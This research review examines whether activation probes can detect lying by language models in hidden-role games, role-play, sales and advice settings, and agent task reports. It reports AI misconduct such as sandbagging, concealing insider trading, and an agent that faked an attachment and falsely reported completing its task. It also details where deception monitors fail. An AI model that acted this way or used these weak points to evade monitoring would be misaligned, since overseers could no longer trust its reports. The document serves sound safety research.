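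In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) designed a chess variant in which hidden information causes similar trouble. Players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and each turn the model states its best guess of where the opponent's royal piece is. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was. Joshi notes that captures are a skewed sample because an exposed piece is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting.

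A single answer may not be stable enough to count as a belief either. Karpov and colleagues asked a player whom it suspected most, five times at each of nine saved points. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point, 42 disagreed. All the disagreements came from introductions and night phases, when players often have little to go on, and none came from the three points in discussions and votes. With only nine points, the result shows little more than that early answers can be close to arbitrary.

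Players usually vote for the player they say they suspect most. In the main DeepSeek set, 176 of 204 votes (86%) went to the player whom the voter had just ranked as most suspicious, compared with 23.5% for a random choice. In a smaller DeepSeek set, only 28 of 47 votes (60%) did. The match is partly due to ranking suspects and voting being such similar tasks. Still, a player's stated suspicion, even when it is wrong, may predict its next vote better than a more accurate belief decoded from its activations, but no study has yet compared the two on the same votes.

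## Whether a model playing an impostor believes what it denies

A model playing an impostor contradicts its prompt when it tells a meeting "I'm a crewmate", but it is lying only if it believes it is an impostor. A probe can separate such denials from honest remarks even if the model has no beliefs about its role, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether the model is lying.

### Three explanations of a successful probe

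The most natural explanation is that the model believes it is an impostor and denies it (the belief explanation). A less interesting one is that the words "You are an Impostor" remain available in the activations, as earlier text generally does, and the probe detects them (the prompt-text explanation). The model may also represent something like "a deceptive character is speaking", as it presumably would when writing a crime novel (the character explanation).

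They make different predictions. Suppose that a probe gives high scores to impostors' denials, and the experimenter then changes the set-up:

| Change | Belief | Prompt text | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The impostor says something true | Score falls | No change | Little change |
| The model has to solve a puzzle to learn its role | No change | Score falls | No change |
| The model narrates a story about a lying impostor | Score falls | No change if the story names the role | No change |

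Nobody seems to have tried the puzzle or the story in Among Us, and the existing evidence is less direct. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso applied a probe to the game, its scores climbed gradually over a turn, so a trace of one word in the prompt probably doesn't fully explain the scores. But the probe also responded to deception by other impostors, which fits the character explanation better than the belief one. In The Chameleon, an innocent player has to infer who the chameleon is, which rules out the prompt-text explanation, but that player isn't lying.

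The way researchers train these probes is another reason to take the character explanation seriously. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes trained on pairs of instructions, much like the RepEng probe in Among Us. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The training leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe may be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the end of the sentence. It therefore can't learn to tell true statements from false ones, only to detect what the instruction changed.

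Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But a model told to pretend to be a deceptive person may represent the character without having the intent, and the training labels are the same whether or not it has the intent. They also note that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

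With the standard pair of instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to lie. On a set of questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. If the labels are right, a probe that detected statements the model believes to be false should have done well on both.

### Truth and falsehood from the same persona

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes still work when a character tells the truth. They had three models play 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and asked questions that the persona would answer falsely. In the ordinary comparison, the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the persona, so the system prompt gave away the label. In a second comparison, the researchers placed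 both answers after the persona's prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
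| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probe in the top row is closely related to the one that scored so well in Among Us. When the persona was the same for both answers, it ranked the true answer above the false one less than half the time. This is a reason for caution about the Among Us scores, which mostly compare players with different roles.

The bottom row is more encouraging for the belief explanation. It covers von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training data includes cases where following instructions means giving the wrong answer. Its results show that a model's activations can carry good information about which answer is factually right, even in a context where the model would normally give the wrong one. A probe couldn't find this information if the model represented only the character. However, the researchers inserted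 the true answers, so the model did not produce them while playing the persona.

They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer follows it. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.170, and six of the other seven earlier probes also scored below 0.5. The remaining probe ranked false answers above true ones in two of the other four comparisons, so its high score here doesn't show that it is reliable. Many probes evidently score disobedience as dishonesty. An impostor that lies is following its prompt, so such a probe could easily classify its lies as honest.

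Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. The default assistant has a stable view about the moon landing, but it has no view about who the impostor is in a particular game, because that fact exists only in the prompt. Their result therefore does not show that a model playing an impostor keeps track of its role while denying it.

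### Why the labels are hard to justify

Smith and colleagues object to an earlier step in many deception studies, when researchers decide which examples count as deceptive. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the poker player is being strategic in the sense that concerns Smith and colleagues.

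Distinguishing strategy from habit requires an experiment. Suppose a dog whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying what its listener knows, but a label on a single transcript doesn't show whether a denial was strategy or habit.

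Role-play makes the labels still harder to justify. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had reason to hide a security breach from the President. It began its reply with "I snap to attention" and went on to describe its own steady voice, as if writing a story. An honesty benchmark would label the reply a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation at all. When they told models in such scenarios to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models nearly always dropped the character.

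A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini kept to this identity under a good deal of questioning. When the prompt instead asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the identity easily. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself. If so, Gemini is making an honest mistake when it says "I am Qwen" under that prompt, even though it would say something different without it.

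One way around these problems is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept that a written plan to deceive is good evidence in current models. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so some of the negative examples may be wrong. It therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects deceptive language in the written reasoning. Smith and colleagues list Among Us as a case where sophisticated deception still relies on written reasoning. A probe that works on impostors that write about alibis may therefore fail on impostors that don't.

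Another option is to train and test on simple lies and hope that the detector also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether this has worked without some strategic examples whose labels are trustworthy, though they don't claim that it will fail.

### What the rules of a game supply

The strongest reply is that hidden-role games provide much of what Smith and colleagues find missing. They explain belief attribution in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, where an observer who knows two can often infer the third. An ordinary chatbot's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its only actions are more words. In Among Us, the rules give the impostor a goal, the log records a fact it has to conceal, and the other players' votes depend on what they hear. The impostor also takes actions that can contradict what it says. For example, it might kill someone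 in Electrical, leave, and then tell the meeting that it was in Medbay.

The role-play objection is also weaker here than in the scene with the President. The spaceship is fictional, and a capable model probably represents that, but the program has actually made this player an impostor, just as a poker player actually holds a pair of twos. The poker player isn't pretending to have a belief about the cards. Smith and colleagues' own example of strategic deception is a bluff in a game. Unlike an actor's audience, who know that the lines are fiction, the crewmates don't know who the impostor is and can lose because of it.

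This reply strongly supports the claims about the fact and the listener, but it gives less support to the claim about the motive. The rules define an impostor's goal, but they don't show that the model has that goal rather than just producing what an impostor would say.

Smith and colleagues suggest using games to test lie detectors without labelling individual statements. If lying helps to win a game, giving one side a working lie detector should raise its win rate. They warn that in Werewolf a detector could learn to identify werewolves rather than lies, so it would have to work in related games too. It would also need to outperform a reader of the players' private notes, since otherwise there would be little reason to look at activations.

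### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue agent has no authentic voice underneath the characters it plays, whether a helpful assistant or an impostor. They would therefore reject the question of what the model itself believes. On their view, a model can't literally intend to deceive, but it can play a character who does.

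They still distinguish a deceptive character from one that is mistaken or making things up. A model that is making things up will give varied answers if the user regenerates the reply several times. One that is wrong "in good faith" will keep giving the same answer. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one context, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer has to lie about a car's age to a customer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a customer who knows only its age.

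An Among Us version would be easy to run. The experimenter makes two copies of a saved game, one in which Player 2 saw the impostor leave Electrical and one in which nobody did, and tells the impostor whether it was seen. A player that keeps track of what its listeners know should change its alibi, while one that has only learned to claim it was in Medbay will say the same thing in both copies. The test would distinguish this reflex from the behavior of a deceptive model or a model playing a deceptive character, but it wouldn't distinguish those two from each other.

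Shanahan and colleagues also describe a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have chosen an object but hasn't. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. An impostor's role is fixed, because the program assigns it and restates it in every prompt, but the alibi may well vary as the object does. Regenerating the same turn could produce Medbay once and Storage the next time.

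Their argument is mainly about base models, which are trained to predict text but not to behave as assistants. They say it is unclear how assistant training affects their view. The models playing the games in the probe studies have had this training, which may privilege the assistant's beliefs over those of any other character. Von Klinski and colleagues assume roughly this when they define lies by the default assistant's answers.

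### Standards for calling something a belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the question is largely empirical. Some sceptics hold that a system trained to predict text can't really know anything. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but as a by-product, humans also track the truth about many things. A model might likewise represent truth because doing so helps it predict text.

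They were less impressed with the probes that claimed to have found such representations. One had been trained on labelled sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. Its accuracy on common facts was over 80%, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original data. This could be any of many properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online.

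In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the same two authors propose four requirements for a representation that deserves to be called belief-like:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another, including across negations, combinations and rephrasings.
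- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

All of these come in degrees. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough, because too many other properties of a sentence would pass.

### One denial, examined

The impostor in Milkowski and Weninger's game is a good test case. It was in Electrical but told the meeting "I was in Medbay the whole time". Suppose a probe applied to its activations as it speaks assigns a probability of 0.9 to "I was in Electrical".

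To count as accurate, the probe should match the log at many such moments, including when the player is lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probes identified impostors almost perfectly, but the prompt states each player's role, so the probes could have picked it up from there. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso didn't train a probe to identify which room a player had been in. That would be a better test because rooms change during the game, though a probe could still pick up the last room mentioned.

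Coherence puts tighter limits on the readings. If "I was in Electrical" gets 0.9, then "I was not in Electrical" should get about 0.1, and all the other rooms, including Medbay, should together get no more than 0.1. "I was in Electrical and Player 5 is dead" should get no more than 0.9. If the probe gives 0.9 to the first sentence and 0.8 to its negation, it is probably detecting a mention of Electrical rather than a belief about it. This check is even more important for roles, because "I am not the impostor" is negated, like the sentences the earlier probes failed on, and contains the word "impostor", which a prompt-text probe would react to.

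Uniformity requires the probe to work also for who killed whom, who voted for whom, and preferably for facts unrelated to the game. But the probes that did so well on Among Us performed close to chance on TruthfulQA's ordinary factual questions. That may be because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone there, but a probe that responds only to deception isn't detecting beliefs, since honest speakers have beliefs too.

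Use is the hardest requirement to test on a liar. Changing an honest player's representation of its location should make it report the wrong room, but an impostor wasn't going to report the right room anyway. To lie well, though, the impostor has to know which room to avoid naming. If the experimenter changed the representation from Electrical to Storage, the impostor should avoid naming Storage and might admit to having been in Electrical. The failed attempts to steer impostors towards honesty didn't test this, because they targeted features for deception, not for the facts being concealed.

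So there is some evidence, by analogy with the role probes, that this impostor meets the accuracy requirement for believing it was in Electrical, but almost none that it meets the other three. Smith and colleagues would require less. In their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find a matching representation. By that standard, an impostor that kills in Electrical, leaves before anyone arrives and then names a different room is a fairly good candidate for having the belief. The evidence for belief currently comes more from impostors' behaviour than from probes of their internal representations.

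### Whether lying changes the liar

A model processes its own earlier words as part of its input, so a denial could affect what it represents later. After a few meetings, an impostor's context may contain many statements that it is a crewmate. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes mostly affect information the conversation is about, while general knowledge tends to stay as it was. Meetings are about the impostor's role and movements, so the model's representations of those could change in this way.

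A model may be less likely to come to believe its own denials in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of Among Us than in a long chat, because each new prompt restates the role and the model's own notes often repeat it. A direct test would be to read the player's actual room from the model's activations before and after a denial, and compare the change with the change in a copy of the game where the impostor stayed silent.

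Role-play alone may do little to change what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as characters whose beliefs conflict with modern knowledge, such as Aristotle on the motion of the Sun. Prompts, worked examples and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on truth-probe readings. This favours the view that a prompted impostor still represents the truth it denies. However, von Klinski and colleagues point out that the false statements in the probing tests came from the user's side of the conversation, so the probes measured how the model represented claims it was reading rather than making.

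Some kinds of training had a larger effect. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, produced a large and broad shift in the representation of truth. A method for training a character into the model produced a smaller shift, which was clearest in the larger model. A model trained to play an impostor might therefore differ internally from one that was only prompted to play the role.

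### Players trained by play

The game studies that used probes prompted models to play and kept their weights fixed. Because the results of the games didn't train the models, their activations provide little evidence about whether a model would come to believe its own denials if it were rewarded for making them convincing.

There is some reason to doubt that training would make a model believe its own denials. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a system that aims to deceive, like an honest one, does better with more true beliefs. An impostor has to represent its role to choose whom to kill, and the place of the killing to choose a safe alibi. If training erased this information, the model would lose more games. But training could leave the information intact when the model acts and make it harder to read when the model speaks. A probe on speech would then miss it, even though the model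 hadn't deceived itself in any useful sense.

Researchers have trained agents on these games since at least 2023, though not always by changing the language model. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), the language model deduces roles and proposes actions, and reinforcement learning trains a separate policy to choose among them. Any skill at deception that comes from the training is therefore mostly in the policy's choice of action, which a probe on the language model would not measure.

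*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the training to the language model itself, in Among Us. It trains crewmates partly by having them predict the impostor from the discussion. The trained crewmates sometimes lie in their messages. These lies would be useful for testing probes, because the prompted crewmates that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso studied almost never lied, but someone would first have to rule out that the trained crewmates were mistaken.

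Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained several open models on six games, including Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler. Rewarding only wins was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward (1 for a win and 0 for a loss) reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked better, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying the teams in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. Other models improved too.

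These are improvements in the models' answers. Sobotka and colleagues found that, in models without such training, probes identified the hidden player in The Chameleon more accurately than the models' own answers did. The training in Avalon might therefore have taught Qwen to infer more, or only to report what its activations already contained. Applying a probe before and after training could show which happened. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have applied probes to models trained by reinforcement learning on hidden-role games, either to answer this question or to examine how training affects an impostor's representation of its role.

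## Transfer to sales, advice and pressured answers

The probes that did best on Among Us were trained on short texts with instructions to be honest or dishonest. If they detect lying in general, they should also catch a car seller who hides an oil leak, or an assistant that reports finishing a job it gave up on. Since 2025, several groups have tested probes on cases like these, and the scores range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same probe.

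### An early success and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their 2025 probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using simple facts and contrasting instructions about honesty. They then tested it on Llama's own replies in longer scenarios, where the model concealed insider trading, played characters with a reason to lie, or deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, although the training texts contained nothing resembling trading or exams.

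They also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive, and GPT-4o did about as well as the probe. A careful reader could therefore see most of the deception, so the result doesn't show that the probe found anything that wasn't visible in the transcripts.

The study also reported very high recall at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, but a replication found lower recall. *Did you lie?* set the threshold by the study's written method instead of its released code, and recall on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs are unaffected. The replication's figure covers only the role-playing scenarios, so recall on insider trading and sandbagging may have changed by a different amount.

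Surprisingly, the correction lowered recall. The code pooled single-token scores, which should have given a stricter threshold than the written method, so correcting it should have raised recall. Short replies may explain the drop. A high-scoring four-word answer counts as a full reply under the written method, but it adds only a few scores to the pool, where the scores from long replies far outnumber them.

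### One probe on ten kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They also trained 16 other probes on the same facts, each with a pair of instructions about one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. The pair for dishonesty under pressure told the model either to state the truth even when it was inconvenient or to give the more convenient answer even if it was inaccurate. These are some of the AUROCs:

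| Test | Standard probe | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The sandbagging score is especially discouraging, since the 2025 probe had scored at least 0.96 on that kind of deception. The models differ greatly in size, and the probes read different layers, so we can't tell what caused the drop. But someone who wants to monitor a new model can't assume that a method that worked on Llama will also work on theirs.

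The right-hand column overestimates how well the probes would do on new data. For each test, it shows whichever of the 16 probes scored best on that same test, and the best of 16 will score well partly by luck. To check how much was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also had a model generate test cases for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help, but not reliably.

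It also requires knowing what kind of lie to expect. When Natarajan and colleagues had to pick one probe for all ten tests, the average rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. *Did you lie?* reports no gain from their more varied training prompts on a broad set of prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) across the models tested was 0.84 for the standard probe and 0.81 for the one trained on the varied prompts.

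The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation between probes on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of wording mattered about as much on the larger model.

Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. One of the ten tests uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts. *Did you lie?* reports a check of Llama's answers to these questions, in which another model disputed the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every dispute meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the "lies" and also 13% of the "honest" answers. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.66 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.77. The real maximum is probably higher, because a model can lie about an answer it wrongly believes to be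 correct.

### The information is there

Models may contain the relevant information even when probes transfer poorly. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of data, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. But such a probe can rely on any quirk of its data set, so these scores are weak evidence about lying in general.

Better evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four. But neither these probes nor probes from earlier work could detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or lies in a set-up that inverts the usual expectations. A probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, which means it mostly ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

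Yet a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so there must be a direction in the activations that works for all these kinds of lie, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. This result doesn't show whether the combined probe would catch a kind of lie that was missing from its training data, which is more important for a monitor.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred much better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models. Chat training may contribute to the poor transfer, as it seems to move the activations for sycophantic lies away from those for other lies.

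### Why a lie in a game may be easy to catch

The standard probe does best on the convincing game, where the prompt tells the model to lie, much as the probe's training instructions did. It does worst on the test of known facts, where the prompt pressures the model and the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. The honest and dishonest answers both follow this pressure, so a probe that reacts to the prompt can't separate them.

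That would explain a score near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.374. In one case that may help explain the low score, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion between dishonesty and disobedience.

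An experiment in *Did you lie?* comes closer to a hidden role. The researchers told Qwen 3.5 27B in the prompt whether the user was male or female and instructed it to deny knowing. They then asked about the user's gender, which produced lies, and about things the model didn't know, such as the user's age, which produced honest answers. The model gave both lies and honest answers under the same prompt, as an impostor would in a game.

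The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on lies prompted in the ordinary way, with different instructions for honest and dishonest answers, but only 0.68 on the gender secret. With a threshold set on ordinary chat, its balanced accuracy on the secret was 0.50, the same as guessing. A different probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?", kept an AUROC of at least 0.90. This type of probe is not a reliable solution, however, because one scored 0.328 in von Klinski and colleagues' test with a single persona.

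Lies can be hard to detect within games too. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank a model's own lies in a game above its honest answers. Part of the difficulty is that the answer an honest model is about to give is also the correct one, so a probe trained only on honest play could be tracking either. Probes trained on play with an ally decoded the true answer at middle layers but its opposite at later ones, as we would expect if the later layers mostly represent what the player is about to say.

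Moustafa and colleagues' probes, trained on other deceptive texts, also scored only 0.67 when Gemma 2 27B tried to convince a user of something false about itself. The 0.984 score therefore seems to depend on how closely the game's prompt resembles the probe's training instructions. The Among Us prompt puts the impostor on a side that has to hide, though it doesn't order the impostor to lie, and most of the honest turns come from players with a different prompt.

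### Five settings with labels fixed by the rules

A game's rules can settle what counts as deception without a judge, and the same approach works for sales and advice. In 2026, researchers built five settings in which the prompt never tells the model to deceive but gives it a goal that deception would serve:

- In Bluff, a card game for two, a player puts cards face down and claims that they are all of the required rank. The play is deceptive if any of them isn't.
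- A maze guide earns more the longer an explorer stays in the maze. A recommended direction is deceptive if it isn't on a shortest path to the exit.
- An investment adviser earns commissions. It is deceptive to recommend the product that pays the adviser most but has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility.
- A used-car seller knows the car's faults. It is deceptive to conceal the fault that the buyer is asking about.
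- A job candidate can reject an offer by claiming to have a better one. Making this claim is deceptive.

Bluff comes closest to a test for lies, because the player makes a specific claim about cards it can see. The seller can conceal a fault without saying anything false, and the adviser may only be giving bad advice. The labels also cover actions, not beliefs, so a player that picks the wrong card by accident has still bluffed under the rules.

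### Finding the sentence that commits to deception

The four models in this study, gpt-oss-20B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all reason in writing before they act. The researchers wanted to find the sentence at which the model settles on deceiving. They cut the reasoning off after a sentence k, had the model continue from there 50 times, and recorded the share of continuations that ended in deception, p(k). The effect of the sentence is the change in this share:

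Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

A sentence counts as a commitment to deceive if the share of deceptive continuations rises by more than 0.3 after it. For example, if 20 of 50 continuations are deceptive before the sentence and 38 of 50 after it, the rise is 0.36. Chance alone rarely produces a rise this large. The standard error is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 0.07, for each share and 0.10 for the difference, so the threshold is about three standard errors.

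Testing every sentence would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used a binary search to find roughly where deceptive endings became the majority, then tested more sentences where their share rose fastest.

In one game of Bluff, the model was still weighing the benefits of waiting before it revealed its cards. The jump came with the next sentence, which began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". In an experiment, human readers often couldn't tell what the model would do from the text before such a jump. After they also read the sentence where the jump occurred, over 90% of those who made a definite guess correctly predicted deception.

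However, the search found such a turning point in only 26% to 44% of the deceptive plays in Bluff, depending on the model. In the rest, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start, or the search may have missed the jump.

### Predicting commitment in a new setting

The researchers then tried to recognise these sentences in a setting that their classifier had never seen. They trained it on four settings, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each setting, including Bluff, as the target. They compared three sources of information. One was word frequencies in the current sentence. Another was the activation vector at the sentence's last token in the final layer. The last was a set of attention measures, which describe how much the model draws on the current sentence and on earlier ones, and how this changes from sentence to sentence. The average AUROCs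 were:

| Information | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Word frequencies were almost useless across settings, because a model that decides to deceive writes about commissions in one setting and cards in another. The activations and attention measures did transfer, but not well enough for a reliable monitor. When the researchers trained on one setting and tested on another, attention scored between 0.618 and 0.688. These scores are averages over all pairs of settings, so the result for Bluff could be better or worse.

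Human readers recognised most of the commitments from the text, so the information is there, and word frequencies are a poor way to extract it. A language model that reads the same sentences would be a fairer baseline to compare with the activations.

The attention measures may also be detecting decisions in general rather than deception. The researchers trained similar classifiers to find the sentence where a model commits to acting honestly, and the attention measures did about as well, with AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.711. A classifier trained to distinguish commitments to deceive from commitments to act honestly would settle the question.

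### Heads chosen in Bluff

An experiment on attention heads gives stronger evidence that Bluff shares something with the other settings. The researchers selected the heads that contributed most to the deceptive sentence in Bluff, which made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. They then replaced the output of these heads with their output from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. In new games of Bluff, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence (averaged over its tokens) by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. Replacing the output of the same heads in the other settings lowered it by 30.7% to 77.3%.

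Almost any disturbance makes one exact sentence less likely, so the controls matter. One control took the replacement from unrelated *deceptive* sentences. For gpt-oss-20B in the other settings, this lowered the probability by 69.1%, nearly as much as the 77.3% from honest replacements, so most of the effect in that model may be disruption. For Qwen 7B, deceptive replacements lowered it by 18.7% and honest ones by 52.8%, which is much better evidence that the heads carry something specific to honesty or deception.

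The researchers also steered Qwen 7B towards honesty at the heads chosen in Bluff, during the first 50 tokens after the cut. The average share of deceptive endings across the settings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. This effect on the model's behaviour is modest, but it came from a direction learned in a card game.

### False reports by working agents

In all five settings the model has someone to outwit. The agents in *AgentDecept* instead work for the user, doing everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps. The benchmark has 477 tasks with some added pressure, such as an order from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches, but the agent can always report honestly.

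In one task, agents had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user it was unreadable. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The dishonest agent got the higher score for completing the task.

To judge whether the agents' reports misled the user, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared them with the log of events. It found falsification in 90 of the 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro on which it reached a verdict, and in 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra. The judge found no deception of any kind in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5.

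The researchers tested probes by running finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading its activations. As with some of the Among Us data, the probes therefore show what one model represents while it reads another's report. GLM could also see the error messages that the reports contradicted. These falsehoods are contextual in Hollinsworth and colleagues' terms, and a model that only read the transcript might have caught them too.

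The falsification probe's AUROC of 0.979 comes from runs by Gemini agents, 37 with a falsification and 295 without. At the 1% threshold, the probe caught 7 of the 37 (18.9%), but a sample this small is compatible with a true recall of about 9% to 34%. It caught 21 at the 2% threshold and all 37 at 5%. Most of the false reports evidently scored only a little below the highest-scoring neutral turns.

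Adding probes for concealment and equivocation made detection worse. The combined detector raised an alarm if any of the three probes did. It had only two more deceptive runs to detect, but its AUROC was 0.943, and at the 2% threshold it caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs, down from 56.8%. Each extra probe adds false alarms, so every probe needs a stricter threshold. This is a problem for Natarajan and colleagues' suggestion of combining several specialised probes.

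### From neutral turns to real alarms

The 1% in *AgentDecept* is a share of turns, while a user would care about whole runs, which last 16 turns on average. If false alarms struck turns independently, 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of honest runs would contain at least one. The AUROC rules out anything that bad, provided that it comes from the same run scores. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranks 2.1% of the pairs wrongly. At the 1% threshold, 81.1% of the falsified runs go unflagged, and each of them ranks below every honest run that does get flagged. If f is the share of honest runs flagged, then

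0.811 × f ≤ 0.021

so f is at most 2.6%. The best case is probably about 1%, with the false alarms concentrated in a few runs.

These limits make it possible to estimate how often an alarm would be right, using the formula for rare lies. The table assumes that the probe would work equally well on every model's runs:

| Share of runs with a falsification | Alarms that are right if f = 1% | Alarms that are right if f = 2.6% |
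|---|---|---|
| 90 in 459 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 82% | 64% |
| 7 in 405 (GPT-6 Astra) | 25% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.7% |

The first row looks respectable because the model tested in the benchmark often falsifies under pressure. The last row uses the same rate of lying as the earlier example of 100,000 statements, where 9% of a better detector's alarms were right. In 100,000 runs, this probe would catch about 19 of the 100 that contain a falsification. Loosening its threshold to 5% might catch all 100, but even if only 5% of honest runs then set it off, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and still only 2% of its alarms would be right.
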